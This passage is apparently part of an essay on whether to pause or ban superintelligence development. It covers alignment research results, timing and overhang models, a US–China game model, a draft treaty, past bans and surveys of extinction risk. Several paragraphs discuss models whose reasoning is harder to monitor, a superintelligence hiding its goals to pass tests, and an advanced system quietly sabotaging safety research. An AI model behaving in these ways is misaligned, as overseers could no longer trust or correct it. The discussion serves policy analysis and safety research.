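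Nobody has measured this rate, since it concerns the chance that a system that doesn't exist yet will destroy humanity. Researchers can measure how well they correct bad behavior in existing models, and some recent results are encouraging. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked the company's model Claude to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy violations. Claude worked on one failure at a time, searching the literature and then proposing methods and training data. It improved the scores on all ten without making the models less capable, and its best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

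If AI systems can do this work, thousands of them could do it at once, and safety might improve much faster than 10% a year. But Claude was working on failures that public tests could already detect, and a superintelligence that hid its goals would be dangerous because it passed such tests. The researchers call measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

Much therefore depends on whether good behavior in training carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test with fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test but not their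 results in separate audits. How researchers train a model may thus matter more than how well it scores afterwards.

A related method did worse at OpenAI, which added a stage in the middle of training that used documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In realistic tests of conversation and independent work, a model trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about bad AIs. OpenAI calls these results early and still hopes that other versions of the method will work better.

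Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is more worrying than the failure of a single method, because Anthropic has tried many.

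Newer models may also be harder to check. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, safety research could make steady progress and still fall behind. A pause would let researchers improve their methods while the systems they had to monitor stayed the same.

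These results may be compatible. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought that most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. One reason for such worry, given in *Returning to ARC*, is that methods for monitoring and controlling AI may all stop working at about the same point, when people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and it could happen before AI is superhuman at most tasks. If the methods do fail together, having several of them would provide less protection than if they failed independently.

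Suppose, for example, that half of a 20% transition risk comes from failures that researchers can measure and half from failures they cannot. During a pause, research removes half of the remaining measurable risk each year and none of the rest. The total falls quickly at first, to 15% after one year and 12.5% after two, but it never falls below 10%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is only about six years. A longer pause would be worthwhile only if researchers had some prospect of reducing the unmeasurable half, perhaps with interpretability or a better theory of how models acquire goals.

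The evidence suggests that a constant 10% a year is too simple an assumption about progress. Progress on known failures may be much faster, while progress on hidden ones could be close to zero. On present evidence, a short pause is therefore easier to justify than a long one, unless the long one is also used for a different kind of research.

### Whether researchers need the advanced system first

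Bostrom expects safety research to make most of its progress in a burst once people have the system they intend to launch. If he is right, an early pause wastes time. Suppose a year of research removes 5% of a 20% risk before the system is ready and 50% afterwards. A one-year pause now would reduce the risk to 19%, while the same pause just before launch would reduce it to 10%. If governments will tolerate only one pause, this is a strong reason to save it for then. Bostrom adds that a premature pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again.

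Automated research also gives people a reason to build more capable systems before pausing. If development had paused ten years ago, researchers would not have Claude's help. Today's AI systems can already find fixes for measurable failures, and researchers would keep that help if development paused now. Whether they should wait for better systems depends on whether AI becomes very useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. If it does, the best time to pause is between those two points.

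Using the advanced system to make itself safe is riskier. A system with bad goals might deliberately do poor safety research, and people might not notice, because alignment research is hard to judge. Anthropic lists this sabotage among the threats its researchers are trying to counter. If it happened, part of Bostrom's burst of progress would be an illusion. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the system might already be too dangerous to keep for study.

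Some evidence suggests that useful work doesn't need the most advanced models. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested their fixes on small models, and Kutasov and colleagues used older versions of Claude. Researchers could continue such work during an early pause, and better interpretability methods might transfer to later systems. They would still have to retest those methods on the system they planned to launch, since results from weaker systems may not hold for it. An early pause therefore can't replace a late one, though it may prepare researchers to make better use of the later pause.

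### Whether a pause makes the restart more dangerous

Bostrom lists an "overhang" among the ways a pause can go wrong. If a pause stops companies from training more powerful models but computer hardware and algorithms keep improving, developers will be able to make a sudden large jump when the pause ends. People would also miss the chance to learn from a series of systems, each slightly stronger than the last, and Agar considered that learning the main protection against disaster.

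Recent trends show how large the jump could be. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing power behind notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, these are equivalent to a 13.5-fold annual increase in computing power. If both trends continued through a pause of four and a half years, the total increase would be about 120,000-fold. That is similar to the low estimate for the difference between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write coherently, and GPT-4.

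Both trends would probably slow, though. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, so a ban on larger models would give them less reason to buy more. Researchers also need large experiments to discover some improvements in algorithms. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, the increase after four and a half years would be about 140-fold. If the pause also restricted research on algorithms, the increase would be smaller still. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want their ban to cover both computing infrastructure and such research, so the overhang is a better objection to a narrow pause than to their ban.

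Nobody knows how much a given increase in computing power would raise the risk. In Binder's model, the effect of waiting on the transition risk depends on whether the overhang raises that risk faster than safety research lowers it. Suppose research alone would reduce the risk by 10% a year. If the overhang raises it by 4% a year, the risk still falls by about 6.4% a year. With a starting risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait then grows from 29 years to 39, and humanity's chance of survival is still about 95%. A modest overhang is therefore a reason to wait longer. Waiting would make the launch more dangerous only if the overhang raised the risk by more than about 11% a year.

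The timing of the pause also matters. If past trends continued, a one-year pause just before launch would allow at most about a 13-fold increase, and researchers would already have the advanced system to study. A pause of several decades could allow an enormous increase unless it also restrained hardware and algorithms. In the worst case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until a dangerous system can run on consumer computers, and no government can then control who builds one.

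Governments could reduce the danger by ending a pause gradually. They might allow training runs with three times the previous computing power, study the resulting models for six months, and then raise the limit again. At that pace, a 140-fold increase would take about two and a half years instead of happening at once. But governments would have to keep enforcing the limits just when companies could gain the most by breaking them.

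## Whether a ban on superintelligence could be made to hold

Many critics doubt that governments could impose a pause. They say that a ban might be good for everyone, but that each country would gain by breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the institute pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

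### The race as a game between two countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests this objection with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In its model, two countries each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a country's chance of building it first, but a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of it, which is a catastrophe for both countries. A country that pauses and still wins always keeps control.

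A country scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses to a rival that keeps control. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If either country loses control, both score −C.

The table below applies the model to two equally capable countries when the winner takes everything. If both race or neither does, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% under one of the paper's settings for how much speed helps. Each cell gives the first country's score, then the second's.

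| Choices | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| First races, second pauses | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.20, −0.31 | −0.53, −1.04 |
| First pauses, second races | 0.06, 0.57 | −0.31, 0.20 | −1.04, −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28, 0.28 | −0.18, −0.18 | −1.08, −1.08 |

If C is 1, racing is better whatever the other country does, so both race and score 0.28 each, though they would have scored 0.50 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the case critics of a ban have in mind. If C is 4, each country does best by copying its rival, so the two will pause if they trust each other and race otherwise. If C is 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races, because joining the race would raise the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 15%.

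We can work out when a mutual pause is stable. Racing against a pausing rival raises a country's chance of winning by 31.8 percentage points, a gain worth 0.318 × W. It also creates a 12.3% chance (15% of 82%) that a victory worth 1 becomes a catastrophe worth −C. Pausing is therefore better when

0.123 × (1 + C) > 0.318 × W.

If the winner takes everything, C has to be above about 1.6. C is then the ratio of how much worse catastrophe is than defeat to how much better victory is than defeat. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of zero and will race. W is lower if a government thinks its people could live tolerably under a rival's superintelligence. At a W of 0.7, a C above about 0.8 is enough.

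When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on how much each country trusts the other to pause. If C is 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause too. If C is 4, the threshold falls to 31%. So the more governments fear losing control, the less reliable inspections need to be.

A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the leading country would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. Once C passed about 1.4, it would pause even if its rival raced, because it would still have a 62% chance of winning. The country behind would keep racing until C passed about 3.6. When C is between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "subversion".

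### How far the model supports a ban

In this model, one of the countries always builds superintelligence eventually, so pausing is a way of building it carefully. The result therefore supports a pause more than permanent relinquishment. Under a permanent ban, a country that cheated would be certain to win unless somebody stopped it. If life without superintelligence were worth 0.5 to each country, cheating would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and the ban would be stable only if C were above about 2.3.

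The model's assumption that a pause removes all the risk is also optimistic. If a pause only halved the risk and slowed a country down half as much, C would again have to be above about 2.3. It could matter more that the model has only two countries, that they choose once, and that each behaves like a single person. More competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain, and a president facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest.

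The model leaves out the risk of war, which is a large danger of racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could make each side fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, for example by finding a way to destroy its nuclear submarines. Even a mistaken fear could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis. They also note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Both points make racing less attractive than it looks in the table.

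Governments act on their estimates of C, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents evidence that these estimates are rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

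This shows that people are worried, but not that any government fears losing control more than losing the race. The paper also counts as progress President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### A draft agreement

If C is in the range where the outcome depends on trust, each country needs a way to check on the other. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition that other countries could join, with a technical body to run inspections.

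The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed techniques |
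| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, apart from approved exceptions such as medical systems |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the treaty would prohibit anyone from repeating a training run that was close to the state of the art in 2025. People could still use existing models.

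The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to keep their chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Countries would have 120 days to find and declare their larger clusters. Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Inside data centers, they could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to see whether it matched. They could also require slow connections between chips, which would make training a large model impractical but still let people run a finished one.

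Limits on hardware are not enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. The draft therefore prohibits research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, place auditors in some organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think these checks are possible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

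If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centers. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters, and the others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### What the draft would miss

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speeds they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years. So the treaty would be much better at preventing very large projects than at enforcing its own limit.

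Small projects would also become more dangerous if research continued in secret. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, in a little over four years a legal week-long training run on 16 chips could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today. The technical body could lower the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers. An entirely different way of building AI might need few chips from the start.

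The treaty's inspection rules would also make the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, the hardest to inspect. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of every member of the executive council, which initially consists of those two countries, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have satellites and spies, and a refusal would itself be suspicious.

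The draft focuses on training and mostly leaves people free to run the models they already have. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, but warned that controls would have to become more invasive once AI could automate AI research. A year later, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. The draft may therefore need stricter rules on AI use than when it first appeared.

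### What earlier bans achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, is the worst precedent for a treaty based on trust. The American decision to give up biological weapons encouraged Bill Joy, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the program existed.

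The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. Large AI data centers are easier to find because they need specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. But countries and companies stand to gain far more from superintelligence than the Soviet Union could from anthrax. Cheating on an AI treaty could also be more dangerous than the two decades of Soviet cheating, because the world might not survive even one successful attempt.

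Scientists did better with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments, and researchers largely complied. In 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the halt with safety guidelines that still ruled out the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Regulators relaxed the rules as experience showed that most of the research was safe.

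Biologists paused some recombinant DNA research in 1974 and resumed it under safety guidelines after the 1975 Asilomar conference, which shows that a pause need not become permanent. But the field was small, it depended heavily on public grants, and few companies had money at stake. Biologists could also learn from contained experiments, whereas MIRI doubts that tests on weaker systems would show whether a superintelligence was safe.

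The rules on editing human embryos resemble the Statement on Superintelligence more closely. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The norm survived because one violation affected only a few children, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, punishing the first violator would come too late.

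Nuclear treaties offer a better model for inspections. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. This record is fairly good for slowing the spread of a weapon, but the same record would be a failure for a ban that a single violation would defeat.

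### How a pause could make things worse

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve More and Kurzweil's concern that the least scrupulous developers might carry on. Countries might also accuse one another of cheating and end up in a conflict none of them wanted.

A pause might also move AI development into the military. If governments stopped companies but exempted national security, secret programs might put more effort into weapons and less into safety. They would also face less public scrutiny, which might make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. The MIRI draft covers military work but allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, so it would not eliminate the problem.

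Strict enforcement creates the opposite danger, because an organization powerful enough to police every data center might become oppressive. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse their treaty, but they argue that racing is worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but it is weaker for a ban lasting many decades, because the enforcers would have much longer to abuse their power.

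A ban might also never end. Bostrom thinks this is more likely if the ban comes from a popular movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The treaty might increase this risk, since it has no end date and either the United States or China could block a change. Its supporters want to lift the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of success, but the two governments would have to agree that the research had reached that point.

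Even a failed campaign for a pause could do damage. If no pause happened and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to those who had warned of disaster. AI companies might respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and sidelining their safety researchers. But Bostrom notes that a failed campaign might also help, for instance if governments that refused to pause funded more safety research instead.

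### Three kinds of pause

These dangers depend on who imposes the pause, and Bostrom compares three possibilities.

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company, using up its lead | A competitor catches up | It may be too short to help |
| One government, within its own borders | The government lifts it | Military exemptions, bureaucracy and rivals abroad |
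| Many governments, under a treaty | The members agree, or somebody cheats | Oppressive enforcement, secret projects and a ban that never ends |

He finds a pause by a leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But current leads are only a few months, so such a pause could be long enough only for the shortest of those his timing model often recommends. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States stopped, but did so alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

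A pause of more than a year or two therefore needs a treaty, which can fail in the most serious ways. Bostrom suggests a limited version in which the United States and China, if neither were clearly ahead, would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirmed that their biggest data centers were idle. This would be much easier to check than a ban on research, and the fixed end date would make the pause less likely to become permanent. It would suit someone who expects a short burst of safety research to remove most of the danger, but would do little to address the concerns of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the work could take generations.

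### When an attempt that may fail is worth making

The twenty-year pause considered earlier was worth attempting even though it might fail. To see when this is true in general, let N be the value of not trying, H the value if the ban holds for as long as it is needed, F the value if it collapses, and h the chance that it holds. Trying has the higher expected value when

h × H + (1 − h) × F > N, or equivalently h > (N − F)/(H − F).

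Suppose the risk of extinction is 30% without a ban and 10% with a ban that holds. If avoiding extinction is worth 1 and extinction 0, and we ignore what people lose by waiting, the expected value is 0.7 without a ban (N) and 0.9 with a ban that holds (H). How likely a ban must be to hold before it is worth attempting then depends on how much damage its collapse would do.

| Extinction risk if the ban collapses | Chance of holding needed to justify an attempt |
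|---|---|
| 30% (no worse than not trying) | Any chance above zero |
| 35% | More than 20% |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 70% | More than 67% |

Someone who thinks a ban has only a one-in-four chance of holding should still support an attempt if the ban's collapse would raise the risk to 35%, but not if it would raise the risk to 50%. Critics therefore need to show both that a ban would probably fail and that failure would be considerably worse than never having tried. The most serious items on Bostrom's list, such as secret military projects, are reasons to think it might be.

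A ban that never ends is a separate kind of failure. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of working as intended, a 30% chance of collapsing and leaving a 50% risk, and a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If a world without superintelligence is worth s times as much as a successful one, the attempt is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × s = 0.69 + 0.1s.

This is better than 0.7 if s is above 0.1. Bostrom's life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an s of about 0.03, so the attempt is slightly worse than doing nothing, even before we count the people who would die during the delay. If humanity could achieve half as much without superintelligence as with it, s is 0.5 and the attempt is better, at 0.74.

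Governments can also reduce the damage from failure by starting with steps that are useful even if no treaty follows. Scher and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips, developing better ways to monitor them and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. If negotiations broke down, the two countries would still know more about each other's data centers than they do now.

### The politics in late 2026

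The United States and China have taken one of these steps. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. "Super intelligence" is also President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't show that the two governments share MIRI's concern.

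Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. The American position therefore currently rules out a treaty like MIRI's, which would regulate AI globally and very strictly.

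China's position may leave more room for agreement. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, the two countries may be closer to the game in which trust decides the outcome than to the prisoner's dilemma. But Xi's support for coordination is weak evidence of this, because a country that is behind benefits from slowing the leader, whatever it thinks about the danger.

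BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained.

Export controls could help or hinder a ban. They give officials practice in tracking chips, and they give the United States something to offer, since the MIRI draft would let members buy chips in return for accepting inspections. But they widen the American lead, and in the game above, a country further behind has more reason to keep racing. They also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which would be harder for foreign inspectors to trace.

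Antitrust law is an obstacle to AI companies that try to slow down together without waiting for governments. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. The lawsuit may discourage rivals from agreeing to extend a leading company's pause, which is how Bostrom hoped a pause might last longer than a few months. It does not prevent a company from pausing by itself or a government from ordering them all to stop.

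## How far estimates of extinction risk can be trusted

Whether a ban is worth attempting depends on how likely extinction is without one, and published estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (the AI scientist Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Yampolskiy). In most surveys of AI researchers and forecasters, the median estimate is 10% or less, but the survey questions are not all about the same event.

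### What AI researchers have said

The most widely used figures come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. They gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

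| Version of the question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |

On a separate question about how good or bad the long-run results would be if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome (the example given was human extinction). The share giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question.

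AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods describes those results as still to come. Newer surveys of experts measure other things. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the most advanced development, but people could hold that view with very different estimates of the risk. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted. But the threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, which is far from extinction.

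### What forecasters expect

The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of 339 experts who regularly make predictions about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026, about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

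| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | Median expert, if it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid column is more relevant to superintelligence, because in that scenario AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, while in the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant. But a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower than these figures, perhaps much lower.

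The same institute asked directly about extinction in a 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Leaving out a few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

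### What the named estimates cover

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He was responding to a colleague's resignation over similar fears. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his figure alongside two others, and the three differ as much in what they cover as in size.

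| Person | Estimate | Outcome | By when | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction | Within a decade | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | No date | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

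We can infer little from Williams's 70% about what would happen if governments acted. Other well-known figures, at least as worded, are not estimates of extinction risk. Scher and colleagues quote the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei's 10 to 25% is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate as 46%, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano gave no number and warned only of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

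One person's estimate can also vary greatly with how the risk is defined. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance, at companies' current level of safety effort, that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to do so. By then, people would have no plausible chance of stopping them. If these AIs don't want to eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that AI will permanently curtail humanity's potential in some other way, such as a war or a cruel dictatorship. Together, his estimates imply a 44% chance (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) of one or the other. If companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would raise the 20% to 50%.

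### Why the numbers may be wrong

Actuaries can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no cases to count, and forecasters get no feedback that might improve their judgment. Even waiting to see what happens would teach them little. Nobody would be left to check the forecasts after extinction, and survival would favor a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.90).

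Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% for the first version and 10% for the version about losing control, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome in the first version. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Researchers on the 2022 tournament found a far larger effect in a separate group of respondents. Estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

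AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a minuscule risk, because they could easily have entered 0% or 1%. It adds that people who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. This is a reasonable case against reading 5% as a minuscule risk, but it doesn't show that 5% is more accurate than 1%. AI Impacts itself says people should treat the results as rough estimates.

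Estimates also depend on who answers. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked several groups in 2012 and 2013 about the effects of AI that could do most human jobs. Participants in conferences on human-level AI gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited AI authors gave it 8%. The conference participants were also more likely to reply (65% against 29%). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience for a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of 40 to 60% before it began. AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% to a very similar question.

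The 2023 survey is less exposed to this problem, because its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%, so the result cannot be due to committed activists. But many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question, and 85% of those invited never replied. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to give a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the share among everyone invited would be about 22% instead of 38%.

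Some researchers don't take part because of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation because he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect disaster, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at University College London avoided suggesting an answer by asking more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential risk is not their main concern. But a researcher could worry most about misinformation, which is already here, and still think extinction 5% likely. The survey's response rate was also only 4%.

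Agreement between sources can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking AI models the 2023 question word for word. The models learned from human writing, including the surveys and the arguments about them, so their answer of about 10% is hardly an independent estimate.

Finally, the argument behind an estimate may be unsound. Suppose an argument implies a 90% risk and has a 60% chance of being right, and the risk is 5% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5%, or 56%. Now suppose another argument implies a 0.01% risk and has a 90% chance of being right, and the risk is 10% if it is wrong. The overall risk is then about 1%, a hundred times what the argument implies. Doubt about an argument therefore reduces a very high estimate, but it can increase a very low one many times over. Anyone who gives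 a figure as low as LeCun's needs to be almost certain of the reasoning behind it.

### What the record on AI forecasts tells us

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked against results, and many have been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd examined 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on the difficult FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

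In 2025, the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with the company's model Claude. The proof came 14 years before the deadline and fits Todd's pattern, though one event cannot refute a 60% forecast.

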